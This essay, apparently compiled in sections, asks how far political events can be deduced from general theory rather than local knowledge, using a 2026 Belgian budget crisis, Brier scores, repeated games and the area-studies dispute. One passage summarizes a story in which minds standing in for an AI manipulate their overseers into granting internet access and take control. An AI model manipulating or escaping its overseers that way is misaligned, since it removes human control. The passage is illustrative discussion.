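# Can political situations be deduced from general theories of human behavior?

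## The question and its terms

Political scientists have long disagreed about how much anyone can learn about a particular political situation from general theories of human behavior. Few scholars defend either of the two extreme views. One is that people pursue power and money in similar ways everywhere, so a good enough reasoner, human or machine, could work out what is going on in a country from a few general claims. The other is that such a reasoner could work out almost nothing without knowing the place, its people and the week's news. How much each kind of knowledge adds seems to depend on what someone wants to use it for.

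### A government that might fall

On 2 November 2026, a forecaster could have asked, for example, whether the Belgian government of Bart De Wever would fall within a year. De Wever, a Flemish nationalist, had led a five-party coalition since February 2025. He submitted his resignation that day because the parties could not agree on the 2027 budget, and King Philippe withheld his decision on whether to accept it, as ABC News reported in *Belgian PM quits after budget talks fail* (2026).

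A theorist who knows nothing about Belgium can still say something. Suppose that parties want office and policies, and that they leave a coalition when they expect to do better outside it. Write S for what a party gets by staying, E for what it gets if its departure leads to new elections, N for what it gets if the departure leads to a new coalition in the same parliament, and p for the probability of elections. The party leaves if

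pE + (1 − p)N > S.

The formula implies that a party that dreads elections (low E) will put up with a worse budget than a party that is rising in the polls, and this should be as true in Belgium as in Japan. But the formula doesn't supply values for its four letters. With the invented values S = 5, E = 2 and N = 8, a party leaves if it thinks elections are less than 50% likely and stays if it thinks they are more likely than that. Two analysts who agree on the theory, and even on the party's aims, can therefore reach opposite forecasts because they disagree about p, which depends on what a king and four other parties will do.

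A similar quarrel in Prague a month earlier turned out differently. The Czech opposition attacked Prime Minister Andrej Babiš's three-party coalition over its draft 2027 budget, which had the second-largest deficit in the country's history, and forced a no-confidence vote. The opposition needed 101 votes in the 200-seat lower house to dismiss the government and got 83 (Associated Press, *Czech Prime Minister Andrej Babiš's government survives no-confidence vote*, 2026). Both governments had budget trouble, but the objections that led to the vote in Prague came from parties outside the coalition, while those in Brussels came from parties inside it. Someone has to investigate each case to learn this.

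The forecaster also has to decide what "fall" means. In June 2026 the Lithuanian prime minister, Inga Ruginienė, stepped down with the whole cabinet. But the Associated Press's *Lithuanian government steps down after coalition reshuffle* (2026) describes a new coalition still led by the Social Democrats, whose leader was expected to succeed her, and major strategies that were likely to stay the same. The government therefore fell if "fall" means that the prime minister leaves office, but not if it means that the ruling party loses power.

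### General theories and local data

A general theory here means a set of claims about human behavior that its proponents intend to apply to any country and period. The best-known example in political science is rational choice theory, which explains political outcomes as the result of actors pursuing their goals as well as their information and the rules allow. Formal theory is political theory in mathematical form, usually a game between rational actors; the inequality above is a very small example. First-principles deduction means deriving what will happen in a situation from general theory, with few or no local data.

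Area studies start with one country or region rather than a general theory, and draw on its language, its history and fieldwork there. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, Michael Desch traces their rise to the wartime intelligence service of the United States. He contrasts them with the later ambition, in the study of foreign political systems, to derive general theories deductively and test them with formal or statistical methods. The two camps had been at odds since the 1940s and fought most openly in the 1990s.

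Local data are facts about one situation. It helps to sort them into four kinds, because a reasoner may have some and lack others:

- Actors and their aims. De Wever's N-VA and the French-speaking liberals of MR wanted more spending restraint, including in healthcare, while their socialist and centrist partners wanted wealth taxes to cover more of a 10-billion-euro adjustment, according to Xinhua's *Belgian PM tenders resignation over failed budget talks, king reserves decision* (2026).
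- Rules. A Belgian prime minister who resigns has not yet left office. The Brussels Times' *Belgian PM De Wever to offer resignation to King* (2026) explains that the king can accept the resignation or open wider talks with the parties, and that acceptance could lead to elections or to a new government from the existing parliament.
- Shared expectations, meaning what the actors believe about one another's behavior. Belgian governments have often carried on after a first visit to the king, as the same article points out. Party leaders who remember this may treat a resignation as one more move in the bargaining.
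- Latest events. A weekend of meetings between De Wever and the ministers failed. Three days after the resignation The Brussels Times, in *Elections, new coalition or budget deal* (2026), still listed three possible outcomes.

On 6 November the king refused De Wever's resignation, and De Wever stayed in office (Diemer, 2026, *Haushaltskrise*). A reader who had a sound theory of coalitions but had seen only Monday's headline would probably have predicted otherwise, because in many countries a prime minister who resigns over a failed budget is finished governing. Here, the rule and the expectation favored his staying. This is only one case, and the refusal did not produce a budget.

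### Explaining, forecasting and intervening

People ask at least three kinds of questions about a government like De Wever's: why it fell or survived, whether it will fall, and what a particular act would change, such as whether the coalition would hold if N-VA gave way on a wealth tax. Debates about theory and local knowledge often fail to distinguish these questions, although skill at answering one is only weak evidence of skill at answering another.

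Explaining an event afterwards is the easiest task to do badly without noticing. An analyst can explain the king's refusal by the Belgian habit of carrying on. Had the king accepted, the same analyst could have cited the disagreement between parties that want cuts and parties that want taxes. Both explanations rest on true facts, but neither would have helped anyone predict on Monday what would happen on Friday. The political scientist James C. Scott observes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that historical analysis almost inevitably makes events look necessary when they could easily have turned out differently.

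A forecast, by contrast, can succeed without an explanation. The Brussels Times' *On language riots and collaborating doctors* (2026), a history of Belgian governments that collapsed early, opens by calling such collapses a habit. A forecaster could count them and compute a base rate, which is how often an event happens in a comparable group of cases. That rate might work quite well for the De Wever question, even if the forecaster did not know what the parties were quarreling about.

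Interventions are harder still, because acting on a regularity can destroy it. Scott gives an example in Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010). Under the Directory, which governed France in the late 1790s, the number of windows and doors in a house was a very good guide to its size, so an official could estimate the size by walking around the house and counting them. The state then taxed windows and doors, and peasants began to build and renovate with as few openings as possible, which harmed the health of the rural population for more than a century. Scott advises planners to presume that they cannot know an intervention's consequences in advance, and so to take small, reversible steps.

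### The case for theory and the case for local knowledge

One argument for general theory is that some regularities hold across countries. Someone who has studied only Belgium has seen a limited number of coalition crises, whereas a theorist can compare those of every parliamentary country. Theory also gives specialists a way to settle disagreements. Two people who have each spent decades studying a country can read the same crisis in opposite ways, and more facts will not help if they disagree about which facts matter. In a 1948 report that Desch discusses, the sociologist Talcott Parsons argued more broadly that the scope of a field's theory is the best single sign of its scientific standing, and that area studies belong mostly to "fact-finding research". He conceded that the simplifications of a young science look useless to practical people, which is a problem for anyone who wants to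 apply the theory to a live crisis.

Clifford Geertz (1973), in *Thick Description*, gives the anthropologist's reply. He borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in which two boys contract their right eyelids in exactly the same way, but one has a twitch and the other is winking to a friend. A camera would record no difference between them. Only someone who knows the local code can tell which is the wink, and Geertz calls a description that includes this code "thick." He adds a case from the highlands of Morocco in 1912, where robbers from a rebellious Berber tribe attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two guests. Cohen went out with an allied sheikh and some armed men and seized the tribe's herds. The tribesmen rode out to fight, but when they saw who had taken the animals, they negotiated and settled on 500 sheep as damages. The French then arrested Cohen as a spy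 and took the sheep. The Berbers had treated his seizure of the herds as a lawful claim, while the French treated it as evidence of treason. To predict how people will respond to an act, a theorist must first know what the act means to them, and general theory does not contain that information.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argues that if a planner had all the relevant information, including all preferences and all available means, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But no single mind has all this information. It is scattered among people who each know something about "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine or a ship with half-empty holds. Statistics cannot include such knowledge, because statisticians must group together things that differ in ways that matter for a decision. Hayek was arguing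 against central economic planning and did not discuss political forecasts, but the smallest tax concession that a Belgian party leader would accept is knowledge of this sort. Coalition talks also have no obvious equivalent to market prices, which reduce how much people need to know. Users of tin, for example, need to learn only that tin has become scarcer, not why.

In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott revives the Greek word *mētis* for practical knowledge that people acquire by doing a thing repeatedly under changing conditions. He writes that *mētis* "resists simplification into deductive principles". A ship's captain can navigate any ocean, but near a major port hands over to a local pilot, who knows its currents, sandbars and traffic but would be of little use in another harbor. Scott counts war, diplomacy and politics among the activities that demand much *mētis*, since a politician, unlike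 a sailor, faces opponents who adapt.

These arguments threaten first-principles deduction to different degrees. For Hayek, the obstacle is access to the facts, and a reasoner who somehow obtained them could do the rest by logic. Scott denies that this would be enough, because *mētis* is more than a set of local values to plug into a general formula, just as speech is more than applied grammar. If Scott is right, even a superb reasoner with detailed information about Belgium would lack something that a person with long experience in Brussels has. But Scott's evidence comes largely from people doing practical work, such as pilots and farmers. A pilot's skill at bringing a ship safely to its berth does not show that the pilot could forecast next month's accidents better than an insurer with a table of past ones.

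The outsider's simplified view is also useful. Scott gives the example of a road that people in Guilford, Connecticut call the "Durham Road" because it leads to the town of Durham, which is what they most need to know about it. Several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher needs the state's name, Route 77. Scott grants that each name suits its users. Belgium's deficit of 5.2% of GDP is like the name Route 77 in that outsiders can use it, here to compare Belgium with other countries, but they can't tell from it which party will walk out. The political theorist Jacob T. Levy (2010), commenting on Scott's work, adds that the planners Scott describes reshape society to make it easier to know, and that they often learn much of what they need for their purposes.

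### Scoring forecasts

Arguments of this kind can go on indefinitely, since each side has persuasive examples. Forecasts offer a way to check. The usual measure is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier (1950), whose *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* proposed it for weather forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all questions. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the original scale runs to 2 and its figures are twice the modern ones.)

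Here are two imaginary forecasters on two of the questions above:

| Question | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Squared error | Ben's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the king accept De Wever's resignation by 6 November? | No (0) | 30% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Will Babiš's government survive the vote on 1 October? | Yes (1) | 90% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| Brier score | | | 0.05 | | 0.32 |

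Ben was closer on the Czech vote but did worse overall than someone who answered 50% twice, because squaring penalizes a confident mistake heavily. Exaggerating one's confidence also worsens the expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. Announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and announcing 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. In general, a forecaster who believes q and announces f has an expected score of q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which is smallest when f equals q. Brier wrote that forecasters who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them were fooling only themselves.

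A record of forecasts tests understanding better than a persuasive account does, because the author of an account usually knows the outcome and can choose facts to fit it, while a forecaster has to commit to a number beforehand, many times. A record also exposes faults that good prose hides. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain fell in only about half of the cases where the forecast probability was 80% or more, an overconfidence that readers could not have noticed from a single forecast.

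The score has limits. A single forecast proves very little, because if Ana says 30% and the event happens, she may still have been right to say 30%. Some questions are much easier than others, so comparisons are fair only between forecasters who answered the same ones. A forecaster can also get a low score just by knowing the base rate. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who answered 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, with no idea which days would be wet. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095. The gap between 0.21 and 0.095 measures how well the forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones. A theorist or country specialist who claims to understand Belgian politics has to beat the base rate in the same way.

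## What perfect reasoning leaves undetermined

A human theorist who failed to beat the base rate in Belgium might have a sound theory but have reasoned badly from it. To distinguish bad reasoning from a bad theory, it helps to ask what a reasoner who never makes a mistake would still be unable to work out.

### How much a strong mind could infer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, thinks that such a mind would need very little data. In his short story "That Alien Message" (2008), humans stand for an AI and slow-witted aliens stand for us. The average person on Earth has an IQ of 140 on today's scale. Stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, about one star per second, in a binary pattern. The pattern stops after a month and a half, when it has delivered about 4.2 million bits, roughly the size of a small digital photograph. Scientists study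 it for years and conclude that it probably shows objects in a five-dimensional space. From a few more pictures, sent ten years apart, they work out much of the physics of that space. Eventually the humans figure out the aliens' psychology, talk them into granting internet access, and take control.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. But he accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that data carry no information about anything uncorrelated with them.

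The second limit matters more for politics. Whether De Wever's government falls within a year is a yes-or-no question, so one bit of information would settle it, provided it were the right one. A million frames of falling apples don't contain that bit, however well someone analyzes them. The humans in the story also learn how to manipulate the aliens only after watching and talking with them, which gives them a great deal of local data.

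A computational physicist who writes as titotal doubts that anyone could deduce even the physics from the apple. Two apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. No webcam could detect the attraction. Henry Cavendish measured the force between two balls in the 18th century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal also invites readers to think how a superintelligence might derive relativity from a picture of an apple and one of some grass. Both pictures are computer graphics, made with software that contained no theory of gravity.

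Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, and titotal, who attacks a stronger reading of the passage, concedes that it allows a weaker one. But the weaker claim doesn't help a political forecaster much. On 2 November anyone could have predicted that the king might accept the resignation, refuse it or play for time, but it was hard to say how likely each outcome was.

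Heninger and Johnson (2023) give another reason for doubt in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They argue against the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that an intelligence with complete knowledge of the present could calculate the whole future. They don't mention Yudkowsky's story, but their argument applies to it. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially, and some uncertainty always remains because every instrument has limited precision. They write that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

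In a chaotic system, much better measurement extends forecasts only a little. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, halving the initial error adds one day of useful forecasts, and cutting it to a thousandth adds about ten. Beyond that, often only the system's statistics are predictable, such as the usual rainfall in November, so even a perfect reasoner would have to fall back on something like a base rate. In some chaotic systems the statistics also shift unpredictably, and then base rates fail too.

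Whether politics is chaotic in this sense is unclear. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a companion piece, finds both chaotic and orderly behavior at every scale from single neurons upward. Some of its clearest evidence for groups of people concerns traffic flow. It expresses skepticism about the evidence from financial markets, acknowledges limited expertise on whole societies, and leaves to historians the question of whether one person can have a lasting effect on history. Chaos is therefore a plausible limit on political forecasts, but nobody in this exchange gives a figure for coalition governments corresponding to the ten days for weather.

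### Acting without predicting

A capable agent may not need the forecasts that chaos rules out. One reader, commenting on an online copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, suggested that the owner of a trustworthy AI would ask it for plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". A second essay, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, uses the bouncing ball to argue that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence. Critics pointed out that the essay's own description of professional players undercuts this argument. A professional catches the ball with the flippers and aims it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the board. One critic added that quick reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another.

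This is a good argument about intervening. A Belgian party leader who wants the coalition to survive doesn't need to know on Monday what the king will do on Friday if she can prepare an offer for each case. But she has to learn quickly how the other parties are responding, so she needs more local data than a forecaster does. Another reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay observed that whoever loses contact with a chaotic system loses control of it. Unlike a pinball, political actors also adapt to being steered. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* similarly argues that a superintelligence gathering data in the world would meet markets and societies that react to what it does.

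The argument is less useful to a forecaster, who doesn't choose the question. A forecaster asked whether the government will fall can't answer with a plan that would work in either case.

Some contests have a predictable end even though their course is unpredictable. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program. An ordinary player can't guess its moves but can be nearly certain that it will win. The Czech opposition, with 83 of the 101 votes it needed, was in a similarly hopeless position. When the sides are more evenly matched, however, a reasoner can know everyone's aims and options and still be unable to deduce the result. This is called underdetermination, which means that the theory is consistent with several outcomes. It arises in at least three ways, none of which depends on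 chaos.

### Several equilibria

In a hypothetical case, two coalition parties have agreed on a budget. Each can cooperate by defending the deal in public, or defect by attacking it to please its own voters. The invented numbers below show what each party gets, with the first party's payoff listed first.

| | Second party cooperates | Second party defects |
|---|---|---|
| First party cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
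| First party defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the parties play it only once, each does better by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both end up with 1 although both could have had 3. Theory makes a definite prediction here, that both will defect, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither party could gain by changing its own strategy alone.

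Now suppose that the parties play the game every month with no fixed end. A discount factor β between 0 and 1 states how much a point next month is worth today. It can also include the chance that there will be no next month. In their lecture slides, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, analyze a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, and then defect forever. A party that keeps cooperating with a grim-trigger partner gets

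3 + 3β + 3β² + … = 3/(1 − β).

If it defects now, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later month:

5 + β + β² + … = 5 + β/(1 − β).

The first sum is at least as large as the second when β is 0.5 or more, so parties who are at least this patient can sustain cooperation. If the reward for defecting alone rises from 5 to 10, the threshold rises to 7/9.

But permanent defection is also an equilibrium, at any level of patience. At β = 0.9, if both parties expect cooperation, each gets a total of 30, and a party that broke the deal would get only 14. If both expect defection, each gets 10, and a party that tried cooperating for a month would get 9. In both situations, neither party has a reason to act differently. A perfect reasoner who knew the payoffs and the discount factor, and knew that both parties were rational, would still not know which situation they were in.

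The cooperative equilibria also differ from one another. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, a set of notes for political scientists, examines a milder strategy that punishes a defection for a fixed number of rounds and then resumes cooperation. With slightly different payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0), two rounds of punishment are enough to sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 0.62. Coalitions using grim trigger and the milder strategy look exactly alike until someone defects, so a forecaster can't tell from their past behavior whether one will survive a public betrayal. A coalition using grim trigger won't survive, while one using the milder strategy will have recovered in three months if each round lasts a month.

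Slantchev also shows that cooperation unravels if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect then. That means defecting in the round before brings no extra punishment, so they defect then too, and so on back to the first round. Belgian parties know roughly when the next election will come, but they also know that they will probably have to negotiate with one another after it. The theorem takes as given whether they treat the election as the last round.

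The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. A player's guaranteed minimum is the payoff the player can secure whatever the others do, which is 1 in the game above. The theorem says, roughly, that if players are patient enough, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives everyone more than this minimum can arise in some equilibrium. The parties could average 3 each. But one party could also defect every second month while the other always cooperated, for averages of 4 and 1.5, because the exploited party would still prefer this to permanent conflict. The theory excludes some outcomes, such as a party averaging less than 1 in equilibrium, but the outcomes it allows differ on most of what people argue about in politics, including who exploits whom.

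Rationality alone doesn't imply that players will choose the equilibrium that is best for all of them. That requires an additional assumption, and a party that cooperates while its partner expects conflict gets 0. The assumption also doesn't determine whether players choose an equal split or a lopsided one, since each is better for somebody.

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people coordinate on the option that stands out to them, which he called a focal point. He asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if they had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. The respondents were from New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there arrive at Grand Central. People from elsewhere might well have chosen another place. One can deduce from theory that strangers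 will look for a focal point, but predicting which one they will choose requires knowing something about them.

Shared expectations are the kind of local data that settles what perfect reasoning leaves undetermined. In Brussels, party leaders remembered that earlier governments had carried on after a first visit to the king, which may have made it easier for each leader to expect the others to keep talking. Models of revolt in which people join a protest once enough others have joined also have several equilibria, because each person's choice depends on what others do.

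### Rules and the order of votes

Suppose next that a reasoner knows exactly what everyone wants. Three voters must choose among options A, B and C, which could be spending cuts, a wealth tax and more borrowing. The first voter ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two voters out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each option loses to another, so there is no majority favorite for a theorist to predict. (The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.)

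The outcome depends on the order of the votes. Assume that the group votes on two options first and then pits the winner against the third:

| First vote | Second vote | Winner if all vote for their favorite | Winner if all think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Winner against C | C | B |
| B against C | Winner against A | A | C |
| C against A | Winner against B | B | A |

If everyone votes for the option they like better in each pair, the option that enters last always wins. The last column shows the winner when voters look ahead. In the first row, the first voter sees that A would lose to C, so he or she votes for B, which can beat C. Looking ahead changes the winner in every row, but whoever sets the order can still make any of the three options win.

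In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied majority voting on policies that vary along two or more dimensions, such as the size of the cuts and the rate of the tax. He proved that if voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, unless those ideals balance in a very special way. If the members of a parliament didn't look ahead, a chair who controlled the agenda could in principle lead them to a policy they all thought worse than the one they started with.

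Real parliaments seldom wander like this. Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that their rules prevent it. A committee may have sole charge of one subject, for example, and amendments may have to concern the same subject as the bill. If members can vote on only one dimension at a time, the member in the middle of each dimension tends to prevail, and the result can be stable. Shepsle called such a result a structure-induced equilibrium. The political scientist William Riker objected that people who lose under a set of rules will try to change them, so the instability may reappear in the rules themselves, though more slowly. Even if Riker is right, someone forecasting next month's vote can usually treat the rules as fixed.

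Rules are also often easier to learn than expectations, since many are written down. The Czech opposition needed 101 votes however many deputies attended, so deputies who stayed away helped Babiš. In Belgium, the king's power to refuse a resignation gave the parties more time. A general theory of legislatures could use either fact, but neither follows from the theory.

### From individuals to crowds

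A third gap appears when a theorist tries to add up the behavior of many people. A good theory of the individual may not yield a theory of the crowd. Economists had a precise account of the rational consumer, but between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that it implies very little about market demand as a whole.

Total demand for a good can rise with its price even when everyone behaves sensibly, because the price also affects how rich the sellers are. In an invented example, a farmer owns ten sacks of wheat. She wants exactly six coins' worth of cloth and eats whatever wheat she doesn't sell. At one coin per sack, she sells six sacks and keeps four. At two coins, she sells only three and keeps seven. A baker needs five sacks at either price. When the price doubles, the wheat they want for themselves therefore rises from nine sacks to twelve, though only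 ten exist.

The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem generalizes this. If there are at least as many consumers as goods, almost any pattern of total demand is compatible with every consumer being perfectly rational. The pattern only has to meet a few mild conditions, such as staying the same when all prices and incomes double. So rationality does not guarantee that a market has only one equilibrium, or that prices will move toward one after a disturbance.

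The theorem is about markets, and it would be a stretch to say that it proves anything about elections or protests. It also allows the theorist to invent any population, whereas a real country has one particular population. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that the theory of markets becomes testable again if an observer can see how income is distributed among individuals. Facts about the actors and their aims probably do the same for theories of politics. The assumption that people dislike paying taxes, for example, is not enough to derive whether Belgians would support a wealth tax, because this depends on how many of them have wealth, how many expect to benefit and how strongly each group cares.

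### The floor on accuracy

These gaps put a limit on forecasts that can be calculated. Let X be all the information a reasoner has, including the theory, and let p be the probability of the event given X, as an ideal reasoner would compute it. The expected squared error of an announced forecast f then has two parts:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the squared distance between the announced forecast and the ideal one, so it measures faulty reasoning. Perfect reasoning reduces it to zero but does not change the second term. Over many questions, the best expected Brier score anyone can achieve with information X is therefore the average of p(1 − p).

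If theory leaves even odds on every question, the floor is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same score a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Now suppose the forecaster learns a local fact about each question, such as what a party leader has privately promised, that moves p to 0.9 or 0.1. The floor falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Only more information can lower the floor, because better reasoning can at most bring a forecaster down to it.

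A mediocre reasoner who has the local fact can easily beat a perfect one who lacks it. Suppose the mediocre reasoner is too cautious and announces 70% where 90% would be right, and 30% instead of 10%. The expected score is 0.2² + 0.09 = 0.13, about half the perfect reasoner's 0.25. The informed reasoner would do worse than the perfect one only if they misread the fact so badly that their forecast fell on the wrong side of 50%.

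The advantage of local knowledge shrinks when theory or a base rate already gives a confident answer. If 3% of governments of some type fall in a given month, a forecaster who says 3% every time has an expected error of about 0.03, and even perfect local knowledge could reduce it by only that much. New information can make a particular question harder to forecast. A rumor of a walkout might move a forecast from 10% to 50%, raising the expected error on that question from 0.09 to 0.25. But averaged over everything a forecaster might learn, further information never raises the lowest achievable expected error.

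None of this refutes Yudkowsky, because the formula rules out only the stronger hope that reasoning could replace the facts altogether. It doesn't show how far human forecasters are above the floor for the information they already have. If people overlook most of what is in their newspapers, a superintelligence might reach much lower scores from the same newspapers. An AI model that forecasts without looking anything up also has many local facts in its X, because its training text is full of them.

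### Whether ideal data would be enough

If information lowers the floor, enough of it might bring the floor to zero. Martin, Hofman and colleagues investigated this in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), using Twitter, where they had far more data than anyone has about a coalition government. They tried to predict how many times users would pass on each tweet containing a link, using only information available before it was posted. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no outcomes, the share that an ideal model leaves unexplained is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the overall variance, which is the same floor on another scale.

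The data came from February 2015 and included 852 million tweets by 51 million users. The researchers fitted their models to the first three weeks and tested them on the last. A tweet's content was almost useless for prediction. Models that used only content had an R² below 0.05, even when they included the past success of the same link. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2, and the user's own past success raised it to 0.42. The best result, on a subset of tweets with complete data, was 0.48. The user's average past success alone did almost as well as all the other information combined.

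A better model or more data might have given better predictions, so Martin and colleagues also built an artificial world in which they knew all the starting conditions. In a simulated network of 7 million users, each post had a fixed degree of contagiousness, and exposed users passed it on at random. They ran 8 billion cascades, a thousand for each combination of first user and contagiousness, to measure how much results varied from the same starting point. With settings that resembled Twitter and posts that were all equally contagious, perfect knowledge of the starting conditions gave an R² of 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% from post to post, R² was only 0.60, probably because more contagious posts have larger and more erratic cascades. Small errors in the starting data also reduced accuracy. In one setting, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in the estimate of contagiousness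 grew from 20% to 30%.

These figures can be compared with the Brier scores above by converting them for yes-or-no questions on which each answer is right half the time. An R² of 0.48 would then correspond to a Brier score of 0.13, one of 0.60 to 0.10, and one of 0.93 to about 0.02. Martin and colleagues tested only Twitter, so these are not estimates for politics. They suspect that other social systems are even less predictable, mainly because the data are worse. Their simulated users also pass things on at random by construction, whereas real users have reasons, and an observer who knew those reasons could predict more of the outcome. The ceiling of 0.60 therefore applies to someone who knows everything about the post and the person who started it, but nothing about what the other 7 million people will do.

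That missing information becomes available only as events unfold. Martin and colleagues note that forecasters who observe the early spread of a post generally do much better than those who must predict beforehand. They deliberately excluded this method, which others had called "peeking". In politics, peeking means following the latest events, the fourth kind of local data. It can supply some of what even an ideal forecaster can't know at the start because of chance and chaos, just as a weather forecast for tomorrow is better than one for next week. On 2 November a forecaster had to guess how the king would respond to De Wever, but four days later the response was in the news. However, someone who needs to know in November whether the government will survive until the following autumn can't wait for most of the events that will decide it.

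## The dispute over area studies and the test case of Japan

For most of the 1990s, American political scientists argued over theory and local knowledge, mainly about which research counted as science and who should get the jobs. They seldom discussed what a perfect reasoner could deduce, but a few made claims about prediction. Japan became a rare test of some of these claims when it replaced its electoral system in 1994, a year after two theorists had published a book on how the old system affected Japanese parties.

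### A quarrel about science

Rational choice theory entered political science largely through William Riker, who took over the politics department of the University of Rochester in the 1960s and wanted a theory of politics like the one economists had for markets. Jonathan Cohn (1999) reports in *Irrational Exuberance*, a critical article for The New Republic, that Riker persuaded the university to let graduate students count statistics toward their requirement to learn a second modern language. Cohn cites a count in which rational choice work made up about 40% of the articles in the American Political Science Review by the late 1990s.

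Robert Bates, a Harvard specialist on Africa, had turned to rational choice after years of fieldwork. In *Area Studies and the Discipline*, a letter to fellow students of foreign political systems, Bates (1996) announced a consensus among academics that area studies had "failed to generate scientific knowledge". The Social Science Research Council had just decided to abolish its committees on world regions. Bates complained that area specialists knew too little statistics and mathematics and opposed hiring people who had these skills but lacked foreign languages.

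Bates was friendlier to area studies in the letter than that sentence suggests. Bates called the field a necessary complement to social science and rejected a proposal to move its specialists into history departments, where they would record data for theorists to use. Bates also wrote that the new tools for analyzing beliefs and institutions could not work without *verstehen*, a German term for understanding people's actions as they themselves do. But Bates wanted a "mutual infusion" of the two fields, and according to Cohn, many readers suspected that the specialists would end up as research assistants.

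John Harbeson, another Africa specialist, protested in the same newsletter issue that carried *Farewell* (1997), which Bates wrote as president of the section. Harbeson argued that a theory of comparative politics must pass tests in several regions, and that much supposedly general theory, notably about transitions to democracy, still rested on American and European experience. This is a serious objection to first-principles deduction, because someone who applies a general theory to Zambia may in fact be relying on knowledge specific to the United States. Bates partly agreed, writing in a second article also called *Area Studies and the Discipline* (1997) that the more sophisticated students of American politics had come to see their own findings as "area-bound".

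The 1997 article gives the clearest account of how theory and local knowledge might work together. The anthropologist Elizabeth Colson had found that the Plateau Tonga of Zambia lived peacefully and shared their belongings, but deeply feared their neighbors' envy and violence. Colson concluded that the fear kept the peace, because people avoided provoking one another. Bates restates this as an equilibrium in which courtesy is each person's best strategy, given what everyone believes would follow from rudeness. Stating it as a game gives researchers more to test, such as the prediction that people should be less courteous to those who cannot retaliate.

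Theorists need history just as much. Suppose a faction leader withholds patronage from an ally. This may be the first breach of their deal or a punishment for an earlier breach by the ally, and Bates points out that the two look identical to an observer who doesn't know what happened before. A first breach may mean the alliance is breaking up, while a punishment may lead to a reconciliation. A forecaster faces the same problem with the coalition partners in the repeated game above.

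Bates was writing about explanation, and claimed only that theory would yield more propositions that evidence could refute. Neither text forecasts a political event. Much of the anger on both sides was about university funding, which fell after the Cold War, and about how graduate students should use their limited years of training, for example on African history or on econometrics.

### Few tested successes

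In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), the Yale political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro accepted the mathematics of rational choice theory and its ambition to be scientific. They criticized the "curious disjunction" between the elaborate theory and its small number of successful applications (quoted in a review by James Johnson, 1996).

Their best-known example is voting. In the simplest model, a person votes if

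pB > C,

where p is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is what the better result is worth to the voter, and C is the cost of going to the polls. If p is one in ten million and B is worth 10,000 dollars, then pB is a tenth of a cent, so almost nobody should vote. Yet people vote in their millions. Riker and Peter Ordeshook therefore added a term D for the satisfaction of voting, which changes the condition to pB + D > C. People now vote if D is large enough. Green and Shapiro replied that this says only that people vote when it makes them feel good or when they feel obliged to. The interesting question is why they feel that way, and why more of them do in some countries and years than in others.

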